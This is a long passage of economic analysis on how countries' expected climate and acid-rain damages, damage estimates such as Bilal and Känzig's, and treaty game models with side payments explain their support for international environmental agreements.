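Of the large emitters, Russia has had the most obvious reasons to welcome some warming. Milder winters reduce heating bills, and farmers can grow crops further north. As the sea ice retreats, the Northern Sea Route along the Siberian coast, a shortcut between Europe and East Asia, stays open longer. But more than half of the country lies on permafrost, ground that normally stays frozen all year. When it thaws, buildings crack and pipelines sink. Hotter summers also worsen forest fires in Siberia.

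The published estimates leave out important gains and losses. Ricke's team did not include rising seas or damage to Arctic ecosystems. Hwang and Tol include heating, farming and forests, but not Arctic shipping or thawing ground. Neither the gain estimated in 2018 nor the loss estimated in 2025 therefore deserves much weight.

At a climate conference in Moscow in 2003, President Vladimir Putin said, half in jest, that with warming Russians might spend less on fur coats and the grain harvest might rise. Yet Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol the following year, which allowed the treaty to take effect.

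Russia's ratification of Kyoto is weak evidence that expected gains from warming don't matter, because the treaty required almost nothing of Russia. It only had to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, and by 1997 they had already fallen to 70 percent of that level because its economy had shrunk. It could sell the permits it did not need. Nordhaus and Boyer valued the permits of Russia and Eastern Europe at $112 billion, and Sunstein writes that everyone was aware of the windfall. The European Union, which badly wanted the treaty to survive without the United States, also agreed in 2004 to support Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization.

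Russia was thus better off than the second state in case (c), which benefits from pollution and cuts its own only because the other state pays it. Russia could expect payment without cutting anything. Its ratification is evidence that side payments work, but it does not show how Russia would respond to a treaty that required real cuts. Putin later promised to make Russia carbon neutral by 2060, but the country still depends on selling oil and gas, so it would have a strong reason to resist deep cuts even if its leaders became convinced that warming would hurt it.

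### Adaptation as partial escape

A country that expects to lose from climate change can also partly protect itself, which can weaken its incentive to cut emissions. Suppose a rich country's own emissions would do 20 billion dollars of damage at home, and spending 4 billion on sea walls and cooling would prevent 12 billion of it. Its total loss would fall to 12 billion, counting the remaining 8 billion of damage and the 4 billion spent. Eliminating those emissions for 15 billion would be worthwhile for the country if it could not protect itself, but not if it can. Countries without sea walls would then lose the benefit of the emissions cut.

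Economists build this advantage into their models by assuming that people become less vulnerable as they get richer. Agarwala and Tol assume that a 1 percent rise in income per person lowers vulnerability by 0.36 percent. If one country is ten times as rich per person as another, the share of income it loses is about 44 percent of the share the poorer country loses. Not all of this difference comes from adaptation, since rich economies also depend less on farming. But the rich country still loses more than four times as many dollars per person, because it has ten times as much income to lose. The cost of cutting emissions is also in dollars, so on this assumption adaptation weakens a rich state's incentive to cut them but doesn't remove it.

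The result changes if vulnerability falls much faster as income rises. In the most extreme case that Agarwala and Tol test, vulnerability falls by 1.44 percent for each 1 percent of extra income, and people in the rich country would lose only about a third as many dollars as people in the poor one. Economists disagree even about whether higher income reduces vulnerability. Most studies of climate damage assume that poor countries are more vulnerable, studies of the social cost of carbon usually treat rich and poor countries as equally vulnerable, and a few assume that rich countries are more vulnerable.

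National adaptation cannot prevent some harms, such as the damage ocean acidification does to fisheries or the permanent loss of species. A country can also suffer from damage in places that could not afford to adapt. Inside Climate News describes how warming abroad could disrupt the trade that northern countries rely on, destabilise the world economy and cause large migrations. Ricke's estimates leave out most of these effects, so a country that seems to gain from changes in its own climate might still lose overall.

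### Whether anyone would really gain

Magraw objects to dividing countries into winners and losers. When he helped organize a conference on the subject in Malta in 1990, parts of the American government were unhappy with the topic. He agrees that the idea is important, because it draws attention to the countries that most need help and may explain why others do so little. But he thinks it can mislead, because some possible effects, such as a major shift in ocean currents, would seriously harm every country and far outweigh gains such as a few extra good harvests.

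How much this matters to a government depends on how likely it thinks such a catastrophe is. Suppose a country would gain 1 percent of its income from ordinary warming but lose 20 percent in a catastrophe. On average, it gains if the chance of catastrophe is below about 5 percent and loses if the chance is above that. According to Sunstein, Nordhaus and Boyer put the risk at between 2 and 6 percent, so the country could expect either a gain or a loss. Another group he cites put the chance of abrupt climate change, which might or might not be catastrophic, at 30 to 40 percent. A country that believed this higher figure, and expected abrupt change to be catastrophic, would have little reason to expect a net gain.

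Magraw accepts that climate change will produce winners in the short term, and thinks the gap between winners and losers is much wider than it was for ozone. This is probably the best answer to his own objection. Hwang and Tol expect the effects on farming and energy use to be fairly beneficial until about the middle of the century, and the damage to grow after that. A minister who will leave office in five years can therefore take the gains seriously while accepting that later generations may lose.

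### Do expected gains predict weaker policy?

If states act on the harm they expect to suffer themselves, those that expect to lose most from climate change should do most to limit emissions. Nordhaus and Boyer's damage estimates fit this prediction fairly well for the years around Kyoto. Europe expected large losses and pushed for strict limits, while the United States and China expected small losses and resisted. India is the main exception, and side payments help explain Russia's position.

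The fit is much worse with the 2018 estimates by Ricke's team. UC San Diego's *New research forecasts U.S. among top nations to suffer economic damage* points out that the European Union had led on climate policy although it faced less of a threat than the United States or India, which had not led. Europe's earlier policy does not refute the claim, because its governments could not have known in 1997 what the team would calculate two decades later. But they did not relax their policy after the estimates were published.

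Carbon prices provide another test, because a purely self-interested government should charge no more for a tonne of emissions than the harm that tonne does to its own country. Agarwala and Tol put that harm at well under a dollar a tonne for Germany, France and Italy. The EU has charged far more, without any noticeable effect on growth. Its prices don't fit Tol's earlier suggestion that countries' pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement resemble a game in which each ignores the harm it does abroad, though that may describe many of the pledges. Either European governments expect much more damage than Agarwala and Tol do, or they care about something besides harm to their own countries.

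No large study seems to separate the effect of expected gains from other factors. Rowlands's test of 24 countries, which combined vulnerability with the cost of cutting emissions, predicted only slightly better than guessing. The remaining evidence is a handful of informative cases, and other explanations account for several of them at least as well.

The cost of cutting emissions explains much of what happened at Kyoto. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 8 percent after the collapse of industry in the former East Germany had already reduced them by 10 percent. Britain also promised 8 percent, and its emissions had already fallen by 5 percent. According to Sunstein, the United States faced by far the largest real cost. Countries that joined without an earlier fall in emissions often missed their targets, so ratification was a poor guide to what a government was willing to pay. Between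 1990 and 2003, emissions rose by 24 percent in Canada and 42 percent in Spain, which had both ratified the treaty, and by 13 percent in the United States, which had not.

Ricke's team estimated that Saudi Arabia would lose almost as much from each tonne of carbon dioxide as the United States, despite having a far smaller economy. That harm gives it a strong reason to support strict limits on emissions, but it has been among their most persistent opponents because it depends on oil sales. In the model, its *λL* is high but its *c* is higher.

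Magraw thinks domestic politics explains the American position on Kyoto better than any calculation of costs and benefits. He lists the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry, powerful supporters of coal in Congress, a general hostility to regulation and bitter partisanship. He adds that the Senate was refusing to approve almost any environmental treaty. It had not approved the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, even though industry, environmental groups, the security establishment and Presidents Clinton and Bush all supported it. Bush told one of Magraw's staff, who had asked why he would not sign the Kyoto Protocol, that it "wouldn't be cool". Magraw heard this from three people who were there, though they remembered the exact words differently.

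These explanations are compatible with Sunstein's. Ties to the oil industry can't explain why no Democratic senator voted against the 1997 resolution, and some senators who feared for jobs in coal states also worried about costs to the country. But American policy changed with the party in power. If expected harm to the United States had been the main influence, policy should instead have become stricter as estimates of that harm rose.

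The official US estimates of the cost of carbon changed in the same way. The Obama administration counted damage worldwide and estimated about $42 a tonne. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States and gave less weight to the future, which cut the figure to between $1 and $7. Under Biden it rose to $190, according to Temple Law's *Market Failures*. The second Trump administration told agencies to ignore the cost of carbon unless a law required them to consider it. DOE (2025), a review for the US Department of Energy, argued that climate change would affect most parts of the economy far less than other influences would.

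Down To Earth's *US emissions caused over $10tn in global economic damage since 1990* reports that the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. This was two months before Burke and colleagues published their estimate of American losses, but Ricke's team had already reported in 2018 that the United States would suffer more than any country except India. The administration still described US payments to international climate funds as an unfair burden on Americans.

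## When a larger damage estimate is enough to change the ranking

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig 2024, revised January 2026) implies that the United States would gain by eliminating most of its emissions even if no other country did. It estimates that each permanent degree of warming lowers world output by more than 20 percent, while earlier studies put the loss at between 1 and 3 percent. The study is the strongest counterexample to the claim that evidence about who suffers matters more than evidence about the total damage. Several earlier country-level estimates already showed the United States losing from climate change, and the new study mainly increased the estimated loss.

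### Why global temperature gives a larger answer

Most earlier studies compare growth in warmer and cooler years, and remove whatever affected all countries in the same year so that a world recession is not mistaken for an effect of the weather. Bilal and Känzig point out that this also removes any damage that a warmer planet does to every country at once. Droughts, storms and heavy rain depend on ocean temperatures and moisture in the air around the globe, so a single country's temperature predicts them poorly.

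Bilal and Känzig's data support this. When the globe is 1°C warmer than expected, extreme heat becomes about five times as frequent and extreme rainfall more than 50 percent more frequent. Unexpected warmth in a single country has no significant effect on extreme rain or wind there. Extreme weather accounts for about half of the economic loss they find. They also find that losses spreading between countries through trade explain little of the difference, so much of the effect still has no identified cause.

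To estimate the loss, they predict each year's global temperature from earlier years and treat the difference between the prediction and the actual temperature as a "shock". They use shocks because temperature and output have both risen for a century and would look connected even if neither affected the other. The shocks come from volcanic eruptions, solar changes and El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that returns every two to seven years.

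They then measure how output per person had changed one to ten years after a shock, allowing for recessions, oil prices, interest rates and earlier growth. In data on 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, a global shock of 1°C lowered output by 14 percent after six years, while a local shock of the same size lowered it by about 1 percent. But no global shock in those years reached 1°C. Most were around 0.1 or 0.2°C, and the calculation assumes that damage grows in proportion to the size of the shock.

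### From lost output to the domestic cost of carbon

In their shorter paper on unilateral cuts, Bilal and Känzig repeat the exercise for the United States and the European Union separately. In both, a 1°C shock lowers output by more than 10 percent at its worst. They then use a standard growth model in which warming reduces productivity, and set the size of that reduction so that the model reproduces the measured fall in output. From this they calculate each region's own loss from one more tonne of carbon dioxide (*λL*), discounting later losses at 2 percent a year. They call this loss the domestic cost of carbon.

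For *c*, they use an estimate by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, of what it would cost to cut each successive tonne of US emissions by 2050. Some cuts in electricity and transport already cost nothing, while taking carbon dioxide out of the air costs more than 240 dollars a tonne. Because the cuts would happen gradually, Bilal and Känzig compare their cost with a somewhat lower domestic cost of carbon, which the third column shows in dollars per tonne:

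| Region and temperature used | Domestic cost of carbon | Adjusted for gradual cuts | Share of the economy worth decarbonizing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, local | 22 | 18 | 30% |
| United States, global | 226 | 182 | 86% |
| European Union, local | 28 | 22 | 32% |
| European Union, global | 216 | 174 | 84% |

About 23 percent of each economy would be worth decarbonizing even if climate change did no harm. For the United States, the damage estimated from local temperature raises that share by 7 percentage points, and the damage estimated from global temperature raises it by 63. The European result is less reliable than the US result because Bilal and Känzig had no comparable cost estimates for Europe and used the US estimates.

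### A larger *L* with almost the same *λ*

The American share of the harm is similar under the two methods. With local temperature, the worldwide cost of a tonne is 149 dollars, and the American loss of 22 dollars is about 15 percent of it. With global temperature, the unilateral paper puts the worldwide cost at 1,367 dollars, and the American loss of 226 dollars is about 17 percent. Europe's share falls slightly, from about 19 to 16 percent. These shares are rough because the figures come from different versions of the work, but there is little doubt that the roughly ninefold rise in *L* accounts for nearly all of the increase in American and European losses.

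Bilal and Känzig cite an average cost of 80 dollars a tonne for measures that cut emissions. At the lower damage estimate, cutting a tonne is worth 149 dollars to the world but only 22 to the United States, so the country would not do it alone. At the higher estimate, it is worth 226 dollars to the United States, which is more than the cost. In their calculation, a tonne does the same damage however much the world has already warmed, so this benefit does not depend on what other countries do. The United States would then prefer to cut emissions whatever others did, without learning anything new about its share of the damage.

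A small country would not cut emissions on its own. A state gains from a cut that costs 80 dollars and prevents 1,367 dollars of worldwide damage only if it bears more than about 6 percent of that damage. If 190 states bore equal shares, each would save itself about 7 dollars, and none would make the cut. The rise in *L* changes the American choice because so much of the harm falls on a single large economy. Bilal and Känzig accept that smaller economies may not find it worthwhile to decarbonize alone, and those countries would still benefit from American and European cuts without paying for them.

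Even the two large economies would have a reason to negotiate. Decarbonizing the last 14 percent of the American economy costs more per tonne than the United States would save. But much of it costs far less than the 1,367 dollars per tonne that the whole world would save, so the world would gain from cuts that the United States would not make by itself.

The study also estimates losses by region. Estimates based on local temperature often show cold countries losing little or even gaining, but when the study uses global temperature, almost every region loses. The worst losses, close to 20 percent of output, are in hot regions such as Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Output also falls by nearly 10 percent in Europe and North America, though the estimates for these two regions are imprecise. A cold country that had expected to gain would therefore have some evidence that it will lose instead.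 The United States would learn mainly about the size of its loss.

### How much the estimates can bear

The new estimates are too uncertain to settle whether even a large economy would gain by cutting emissions on its own. In the 2026 revision, Bilal and Känzig put the worldwide cost of carbon at 1,207 dollars a tonne, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 399 to 2,015. If the United States bears 17 percent of the harm, its share at the bottom of that range would be less than 70 dollars a tonne, which is below the average cost of a cut. The separate estimate for the United States is even less certain, and Bilal and Känzig advise "some caution" in interpreting it.

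Their central estimate has also changed between versions, from 1,065 dollars in 2024 to 1,367 and now 1,207. All three are several times the 149 dollars they get using local temperature, so these revisions matter less than the choice of temperature measure.

More conventional methods put the American domestic cost close to the threshold. In *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025) recalculated the results of several studies with the same assumptions about population, growth and warming. Most of them are economists at the Environmental Protection Agency, writing in their own names. In a version dated October 2026, they estimated that a tonne emitted in 2030 would cost the United States between 10 and 65 dollars. When they added deaths from heat and wildfire smoke, which GDP does not measure, the range rose to between 46 and 99 dollars.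 The United States might therefore gain from an 80-dollar cut even if Bilal and Känzig are wrong about global temperature. Kopits and colleagues left out the Bilal and Känzig estimate because studying world temperature over time makes it harder to rule out the effects of other things that changed in the same years.

Bilal and Känzig's larger damage estimate did badly in a test at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *When Forecasts Meet Reality* (Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues, 2026) started from the IMF's own growth forecasts, which do not take climate projections into account. It added the damage that each of nine methods predicted for the 2010s and checked whether the forecasts became more accurate. Most of the methods improved the forecasts a little, but Bilal and Känzig's made them considerably worse. The most severe methods predicted that output per person would shrink in several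 countries where it did not.

Bilal and Känzig argue that nobody noticed such large losses because warming comes in small steps, so its effects are hard to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations. They estimate that world output per person would now be more than 20 percent higher if the planet had not warmed since 1960. The IMF test casts some doubt on their explanation but doesn't refute it. Forecasters who extrapolate from past growth may already have included some of the slowdown, in which case adding the damage counts part of it twice. Even the most successful method removed only about 6 percent of the forecast error, and Emmerling and colleagues say that a poor result over a few years does not necessarily invalidate a projection to 2100.

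### Can anyone estimate the damage this way?

Curtin and Burgess (2026) go further in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, arguing that historical data cannot reveal how climate affects GDP, whichever temperature economists use. The effect differs from country to country and changes as countries grow richer. El Salvador and Iraq, for example, have the same average temperature, but warm years go with higher output in one and lower output in the other. Each country provides only one observation a year, so researchers must assume that some of these differences do not exist, and their estimates depend on which ones they ignore.

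Curtin and Burgess tested this by repeating three well-known studies. In one from 2015, removing six of more than 6,000 observations reduced the estimated effect by about a quarter. According to Curtin, such observations include economic disasters, like the Rwandan genocide, that happened to fall in unusually hot or cold years.

Curtin and Burgess object to Bilal and Känzig's study for a different reason, since its results do not depend on a few extreme years. The study assumes that a natural temperature shock affects the economy only through temperature. But El Niño also shifts rainfall and winds, and 0.1°C of warming from El Niño may not do the same damage as 0.1°C from greenhouse gases. Bilal and Känzig report that their results barely change when they allow for El Niño, but Curtin and Burgess found that the results since 1960, which the main damage estimate is based on, are sensitive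 to this adjustment. Results from the longer record, which starts in 1860, were more robust, but that record covers only 43 countries and omits many of those most exposed to the climate.

The critics' argument means that a government should not treat the 226-dollar estimate as a measurement. The argument does not apply to estimates that add up damage to farming, health and coasts separately, and the critics do not conclude that climate change is harmless. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal, published Bilal and Känzig's paper in 2026, so the estimate is serious, but economists have not agreed on whether its method works.

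The EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, raises a more practical problem for a government that wants to know how much climate change would harm its own country. Owen and Schneider (2026) summarize the institute's June position paper in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*. They welcome Bilal and Känzig's study as a test of whether local methods miss damage that all countries share, but object that it reduces very different places and industries to a single link between temperature and output, which hides where the losses fall and how far adaptation could reduce them. The institute has an interest in the older approach because its own products are built on local data, but Bilal and Känzig concede that their method is limited in both respects. If rich countries adapt far more than they have so far, their own harm could be much smaller than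 these estimates suggest.

### The retraction of a separate study

Some of the distrust of high damage estimates comes from a different paper. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated in *Nature* that climate change would cost the world 38 trillion dollars a year by 2049. They retracted the paper in December 2025 (Retraction Watch 2025), after critics found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. Including that one country raised the projected loss of world output by 2100 from close to the level in similar studies to 62 percent, about three times that level.

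Another critic, Christof Schötz, showed that the paper understated its uncertainty because it treated regions with closely linked economies as independent. After the researchers corrected their data and method, their estimate of the loss of income after 26 years fell only from 19 to 17 percent, with a wider margin of error. Schötz replied that the correction still ignored many links between distant regions.

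The retraction shows how easily one country's faulty statistics can inflate an estimate of *L* for the whole world, and it gives governments that dislike high estimates a reason to doubt later ones. It is not evidence against Bilal and Känzig's estimate, which is based on different data and a different method.

### What governments have done with the numbers

In *Cargo Cult Climate Economics* (2026), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a prominent critic of this research, lists ten uses of such estimates in regulation, finance and law. The retracted paper appears in scenarios that central banks use to test how banks would cope with climate change, and in an analysis by the US Congressional Budget Office. Bilal and Känzig's work appears only in lawsuits, where expert witnesses use it to argue that oil companies owe more in damages. Owen and Schneider thought in June 2026 that it could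 inform the central banks' next scenarios. In none of these uses did a government decide to cut emissions because its own country would lose more than it had thought.

Pielke's list is not a complete survey, and a study that reached its final form in 2026 has had little time to influence policy. The European Union's carbon price is not an example of that influence, because the EU adopted it long before the study appeared. The American government has moved in the opposite direction. Its agencies now mostly ignore the cost of carbon, so most of their decisions would be the same whether that cost was 22 dollars or 226.

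## When learning who is harmed divides states

Bilal and Känzig's estimate raised the expected losses of almost every region. Evidence only about how the harm is divided among countries cannot do that, because a larger share for one means a smaller share for others. Governments that expect a smaller share may then lose interest in a treaty, so some economists have argued that states should negotiate before they learn who will suffer.

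### The veil of uncertainty

In 1985, Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people who don't know whether a constitutional rule will help or hurt them tend to accept one that would be fair wherever they ended up. They called this ignorance the veil of uncertainty, and the political scientist Oran Young later applied the idea to environmental treaties. For example, two towns might easily agree to split the cost of a flood barrier while neither knows which of them the river will reach. Once a survey shows that only one is at risk, the other has no reason to pay.

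Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, finds these arguments persuasive but notes that neither Young nor Brennan and Buchanan put them in mathematical form, and that other researchers had reached the opposite conclusion. The economist Richard Cooper studied treaties against infectious diseases and found that governments cooperated only after they had largely settled questions of cause and effect. Until then, they did not know whether a joint measure would help anyone, whereas governments in Young's cases know that it will help but not who will benefit most.

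Ignorance about who will benefit can also block a useful change. Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning*, cite a result by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik about trade reform. Suppose 40 of 100 voters know they would gain from a reform, and 20 of the other 60 would gain too, but nobody knows which 20. Each of the 60 has a one in three chance of gaining, so all of them may vote against a reform that would benefit a majority.

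### Three countries, before and after learning

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, worked out what the veil does to a treaty. In their model, three countries suffer from the same pollutant and each can cut its emissions by any amount. If *y*ᵢ is country *i*'s cut, its payoff is

*b*ᵢ(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃) − (*c*/2)*y*ᵢ²

The first part is what the country gains from all countries' cuts. Its harm value, *b*ᵢ, is the damage it avoids when any country cuts by one unit, which equals *λL*. The second part is the cost of its own cut, which rises with the square of the cut's size, so doubling the cut quadruples the cost.

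The countries first choose whether to join an agreement, and then choose their cuts. Members pick the cuts that are best for the group, while each outsider picks the cut that is best for itself. If *c* is 1, an outsider cuts by its own harm value and each member cuts by the sum of all the members' harm values. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

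Suppose the three harm values are 1, 2 and 3, but no country knows which one applies to it. Each expects 2, so all three are in the same position. If they all join, each cuts 6 and expects a payoff of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. The table compares this with what happens once they know their own values.

| | Harm value 1 | Harm value 2 | Harm value 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning: all three join | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
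| Before learning: a country that leaves gets | 18 | 18 | 18 | |
| After learning: all three join | 0 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| After learning: a country that leaves gets | 10.5 | 18 | 22.5 | |
| After learning: no agreement | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 29 |

After learning, the least harmed country leaves because the cuts would cost it 18 and are worth only 18 to it. The other two can't sustain an agreement alone, because the middle country would get 9.5 inside it and 10 outside. Nobody cooperates, and the total payoff falls from 54 to 29. Na and Shin conclude that the social value of better scientific information "may well be negative" in such circumstances.

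In this example, evidence about who suffers destroys an agreement that would otherwise have held, even though the harm reaches every country and none can pay to escape it. Those are the conditions under which such evidence should most encourage cooperation.

The agreement was fragile even before learning, though, because a country did exactly as well by leaving as by staying. It stayed only because the model assumes that an indifferent country joins. The payoff function implies that a member of a three-country agreement will stay only if it bears at least a third of the members' combined harm. All three can meet that condition only if they suffer equally, so any inequality drives one out. Agreements between two countries are less sensitive to inequality, since the less harmed country will stay if it suffers at least 71 percent as much as the other.

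### More countries, and uncertainty about size

Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, extended the model to any number of countries, with harm values of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to the number of countries. Without learning, three countries form a stable agreement, however many countries there are. After learning, only the two that suffer most form one, provided there are at least four countries. With four, the top two harm values are 3 and 4, and 3 is 75 percent of 4. With three, they are 2 and 3, which are too far apart for a stable agreement.

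They also considered countries that join before they learn and choose their cuts afterwards. Three countries still join, but if the world has four or more, the total payoff is lower than if nobody had learned anything. This is because countries outside the agreement that know their own harm cut in proportion to it, so badly harmed countries make expensive cuts while others leave cheap ones undone. If countries with harm values of 1, 2 and 3 each act alone, their cuts cost 0.5, 2 and 4.5, or 7 in total. Equal cuts of 2 would achieve the same total reduction for 6.

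By contrast, learning the size of a harm that all countries share equally raises their expected payoff. In an example with three countries, all have the same harm value, which is either 1 or 3 with equal probability. They are still identical after learning which it is, so all three stay in the agreement. Without learning, each country cuts 6 and expects a payoff of 18. With learning, each cuts 3 if the harm value is 1, for a payoff of 4.5, and 9 if it is 3, for a payoff of 40.5. The expected payoff rises to 22.5 even though the average cut is still 6, because countries cut more when cuts are worth more.

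In this model, evidence about *L* helps cooperation, while evidence about *λ* hurts it. Every country starts out expecting an average share of the harm, so those that learn they will suffer less than average see less reason to contribute.

### What side payments can repair

In the three-country example, the worst-hit country would get 36 from an agreement among all three and only 22.5 by leaving it. It can therefore pay the least harmed country 12 to stay. Their payoffs become 24 and 12, which is more than each would get by leaving, so the agreement survives.

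Finus and Pintassilgo show that suitable payments can hold any three countries together in an agreement. With eight or fewer countries, the stable agreement has three members whether or not countries learn who is harmed. With nine or more, it is larger on average when they learn. The first four-country agreement to become possible joins the worst-hit country, with a harm value of 9, to the three that suffer least, with values of 1, 2 and 3. Countries that suffer little would cut little on their own, so they have many cheap cuts left, and the worst-hit country has good reason to pay for them. Learning raises the total payoff only when there are ten or more countries, because countries outside the agreement still divide their cuts inefficiently.

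The number nine matters only because each country added to the model has a larger harm value than the last, so adding countries increases inequality, which makes the payments worthwhile. Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, finds the same pattern among four countries. Payments can keep all four in one agreement if they bear 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent of the harm, but not if they bear 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent.

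These payments go from the countries that suffer most to those that suffer least, so the worst-hit countries need money to make them. The countries that paid under the ozone treaty were rich, but many of those that expect the largest losses from climate change are poor. Kolstad calls the idea of the South paying the North to cut its emissions "obviously a political non-starter".

### What the result depends on

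Na and Shin assume that countries begin with identical expectations, which real governments rarely do. By the time of the Kyoto talks, American officials already had estimates in which the United States would lose much less than India or Europe. Negotiating early will not make such a government ignorant of how its losses are likely to compare with others'. Finus and Pintassilgo regard pure uncertainty about how the gains from cooperation will be distributed as a special case, and expect ignorance to help only if states are more uncertain about that distribution than about the size of the gains.

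The result also depends on what a country expects to happen when it leaves. In Na and Shin's model, the remaining members keep cooperating, which makes leaving attractive. Fujita shows that if any departure ends the whole agreement, and members can make side payments, every country will join whether negotiations come before or after learning. He therefore doubts that timing matters much. But he knows of no environmental treaty with such a rule, and the threat is hard to believe because members would hurt themselves by ending the treaty.

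The model also assumes that a country that joins before learning who is harmed cannot withdraw afterwards. Real treaties usually allow withdrawal, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. If the least harmed country in the table could withdraw after learning that its payoff was 0, signing early would only delay the break-up.

Evidence that a danger is larger can also reduce the number of countries that join an agreement. Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph used a simpler model in which each country either stops polluting or pollutes at the maximum. Suppose that a country's cut costs it 1 and saves every country 0.1. Cutting pays for a group only if it has at least ten members, because ten times 0.1 is 1. If one of the ten left, the other nine would stop cutting, so nobody leaves. If each cut saved every country 0.5, two members would be enough, and the stable agreement would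 shrink from ten countries to two. In this model, countries usually do best, on average, without learning how large the danger is.

Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018), in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, found, however, that if governments strongly dislike risk, learning the size of the damage before deciding whether to join is better over most of the range they examined. They suggest that this may help explain why a substantial climate agreement took so long. The models show that better evidence can break up an agreement, but which evidence does so differs from model to model.

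### Acid rain and the blame matrices

In the 1970s, scientists worked out which European countries were sending acid rain to which others. Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and can fall hundreds of miles away, where it kills fish and damages soils. In a 1967 newspaper article, the Swedish scientist Svante Odén had already blamed Europe's growing emissions for the increasing acidity of rain and lakes, and described the problem as chemical warfare among nations.

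Other governments were sceptical. According to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019), the air pollution committee of the OECD, an organization of industrial countries, thought of sulphur as a local problem that tall chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate changed the committee's mind by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed from one continent to another.

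A project involving eleven countries then traced the sulphur and reported its results in 1977. It produced tables that people called "blame matrices", with a column for each country that emits sulphur and a row for each country where it lands. Norway's row shows how much sulphur reaches Norway from each country, and Britain's column shows where British sulphur lands. The diagonal shows how much of each country's sulphur lands within its own borders.

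Sprinz (1990), in *International Environment Threats through Transboundary Acidification*, analysed a later table of this kind, covering 25 countries in 1980. Britain itself emitted more than 80 percent of the sulphur that European countries deposited on it, and Spain's figure was similar. Most of the sulphur deposited on Austria, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland came from abroad, and three of the four emitted no more than a fifth of what fell on them. Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Austria were net importers of sulphur, while Britain, Belgium, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary were among the leading net exporters.

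The harm sulphur does depends on the soil as well as on how much falls. By Sprinz's figures, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Belgium and Hungary received the most sulphur per square metre, and the Scandinavian countries some of the least. Yet Scandinavian lakes lost their fish. AirClim's *Affected areas in Europe* explains that soils can neutralize acid if their minerals weather easily, and that the minerals in much of Scandinavia's soil do not. A small amount of sulphur could therefore do a lot of harm there.

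Learning who suffers does not always make agreement harder. The talks continued after 1977, and governments signed a convention on air pollution in 1979. There was no existing consensus for the matrices to break up, because most governments had not believed that they shared a problem. In Na and Shin's model, by contrast, countries know from the start that the pollution crosses borders and hurts everybody.

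But the matrices did not lead every country to cooperate either. Some of the countries with the strongest interest in controls formed a club that aimed to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent. Twenty-one countries signed a 1985 protocol based on that target, but Britain did not. That is far more than the two or three members possible without side payments in models like Na and Shin's. One reason may be that signing did not always lead to quick cuts. Grennfelt and colleagues report that several East European countries signed and then made very slow progress.

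### West Germany changes sides and Britain does not

In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was threatening Europe's forests. His long-term experiments in the Solling hills suggested that sulphur had changed the soil's chemistry and released aluminium, which can injure roots. Newspapers printed many photographs of dying trees, often from the heavily polluted borderlands of Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. In 1982 West Germany, which had opposed international controls, began to press for them. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta attribute the reversal to what Germans had learned about damage to their own forests.

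This is better evidence for the claim than the ozone case. Sweden had been complaining about its lakes for more than a decade, and the blame matrices had shown that foreign sulphur was reaching them. West Germany did not change its policy in response, but reports of damage at home led it to do so within about two years. The rise of the Greens and other influences pushed policy in the same direction. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also found that countries hoping to sell pollution-control equipment favoured stricter rules on acid rain, as they had on ozone.

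The damage to forests was smaller than newspapers had led people to expect. Grennfelt and colleagues, who include some of the scientists involved from early on, describe the alarms as "often exaggerated". Surveys found thinning crowns and other damage, but researchers struggled to prove that acid rain was the cause, or the only one. It is hard to say how wrong the forecasts were, because the emissions they were based on also fell. Europe now emits at least 80 percent less sulphur dioxide than at its peak. West Germany had changed its policy in response to perceived harm that was probably greater than the true harm, and it kept the new policy when the doubts emerged.

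Britain's position makes sense given its row and column in the table. Less than a fifth of the sulphur landing on Britain came from other European countries, so a treaty that made its neighbours cut their emissions would have done little for it. Much of the sulphur it sent abroad fell on countries that could offer nothing comparable in return. Most of the sulphur that fell on Britain was its own, and the table does not explain why it made no large cuts for its own sake. Presumably the government thought the damage at home did not justify the cost of filters.

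Researchers disagree about how far this pattern holds. Sunneva Sætevik, studying North Sea pollution, found that net importers of pollution favoured stricter rules than net exporters, and that a state's balance of imported and exported pollution predicted its position better than its ecological vulnerability did. But Sprinz (1992), in *The Impact of International and Domestic Factors*, tested several explanations for why countries backed acid rain rules and found only minor support for those based on the exchange of pollution. The cost of controls and access to technology were more closely associated with a country's position.

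East Germany shows why cost matters so much. It was among the largest exporters of sulphur, but it also had the heaviest sulphur fall per square metre in Sprinz's table, so it had a strong reason to want cleaner air. Yet emissions in Eastern Europe did not fall substantially until around 1990, when communist governments lost power and much of the region's industry collapsed.

### How well vulnerability and cost predicted positions

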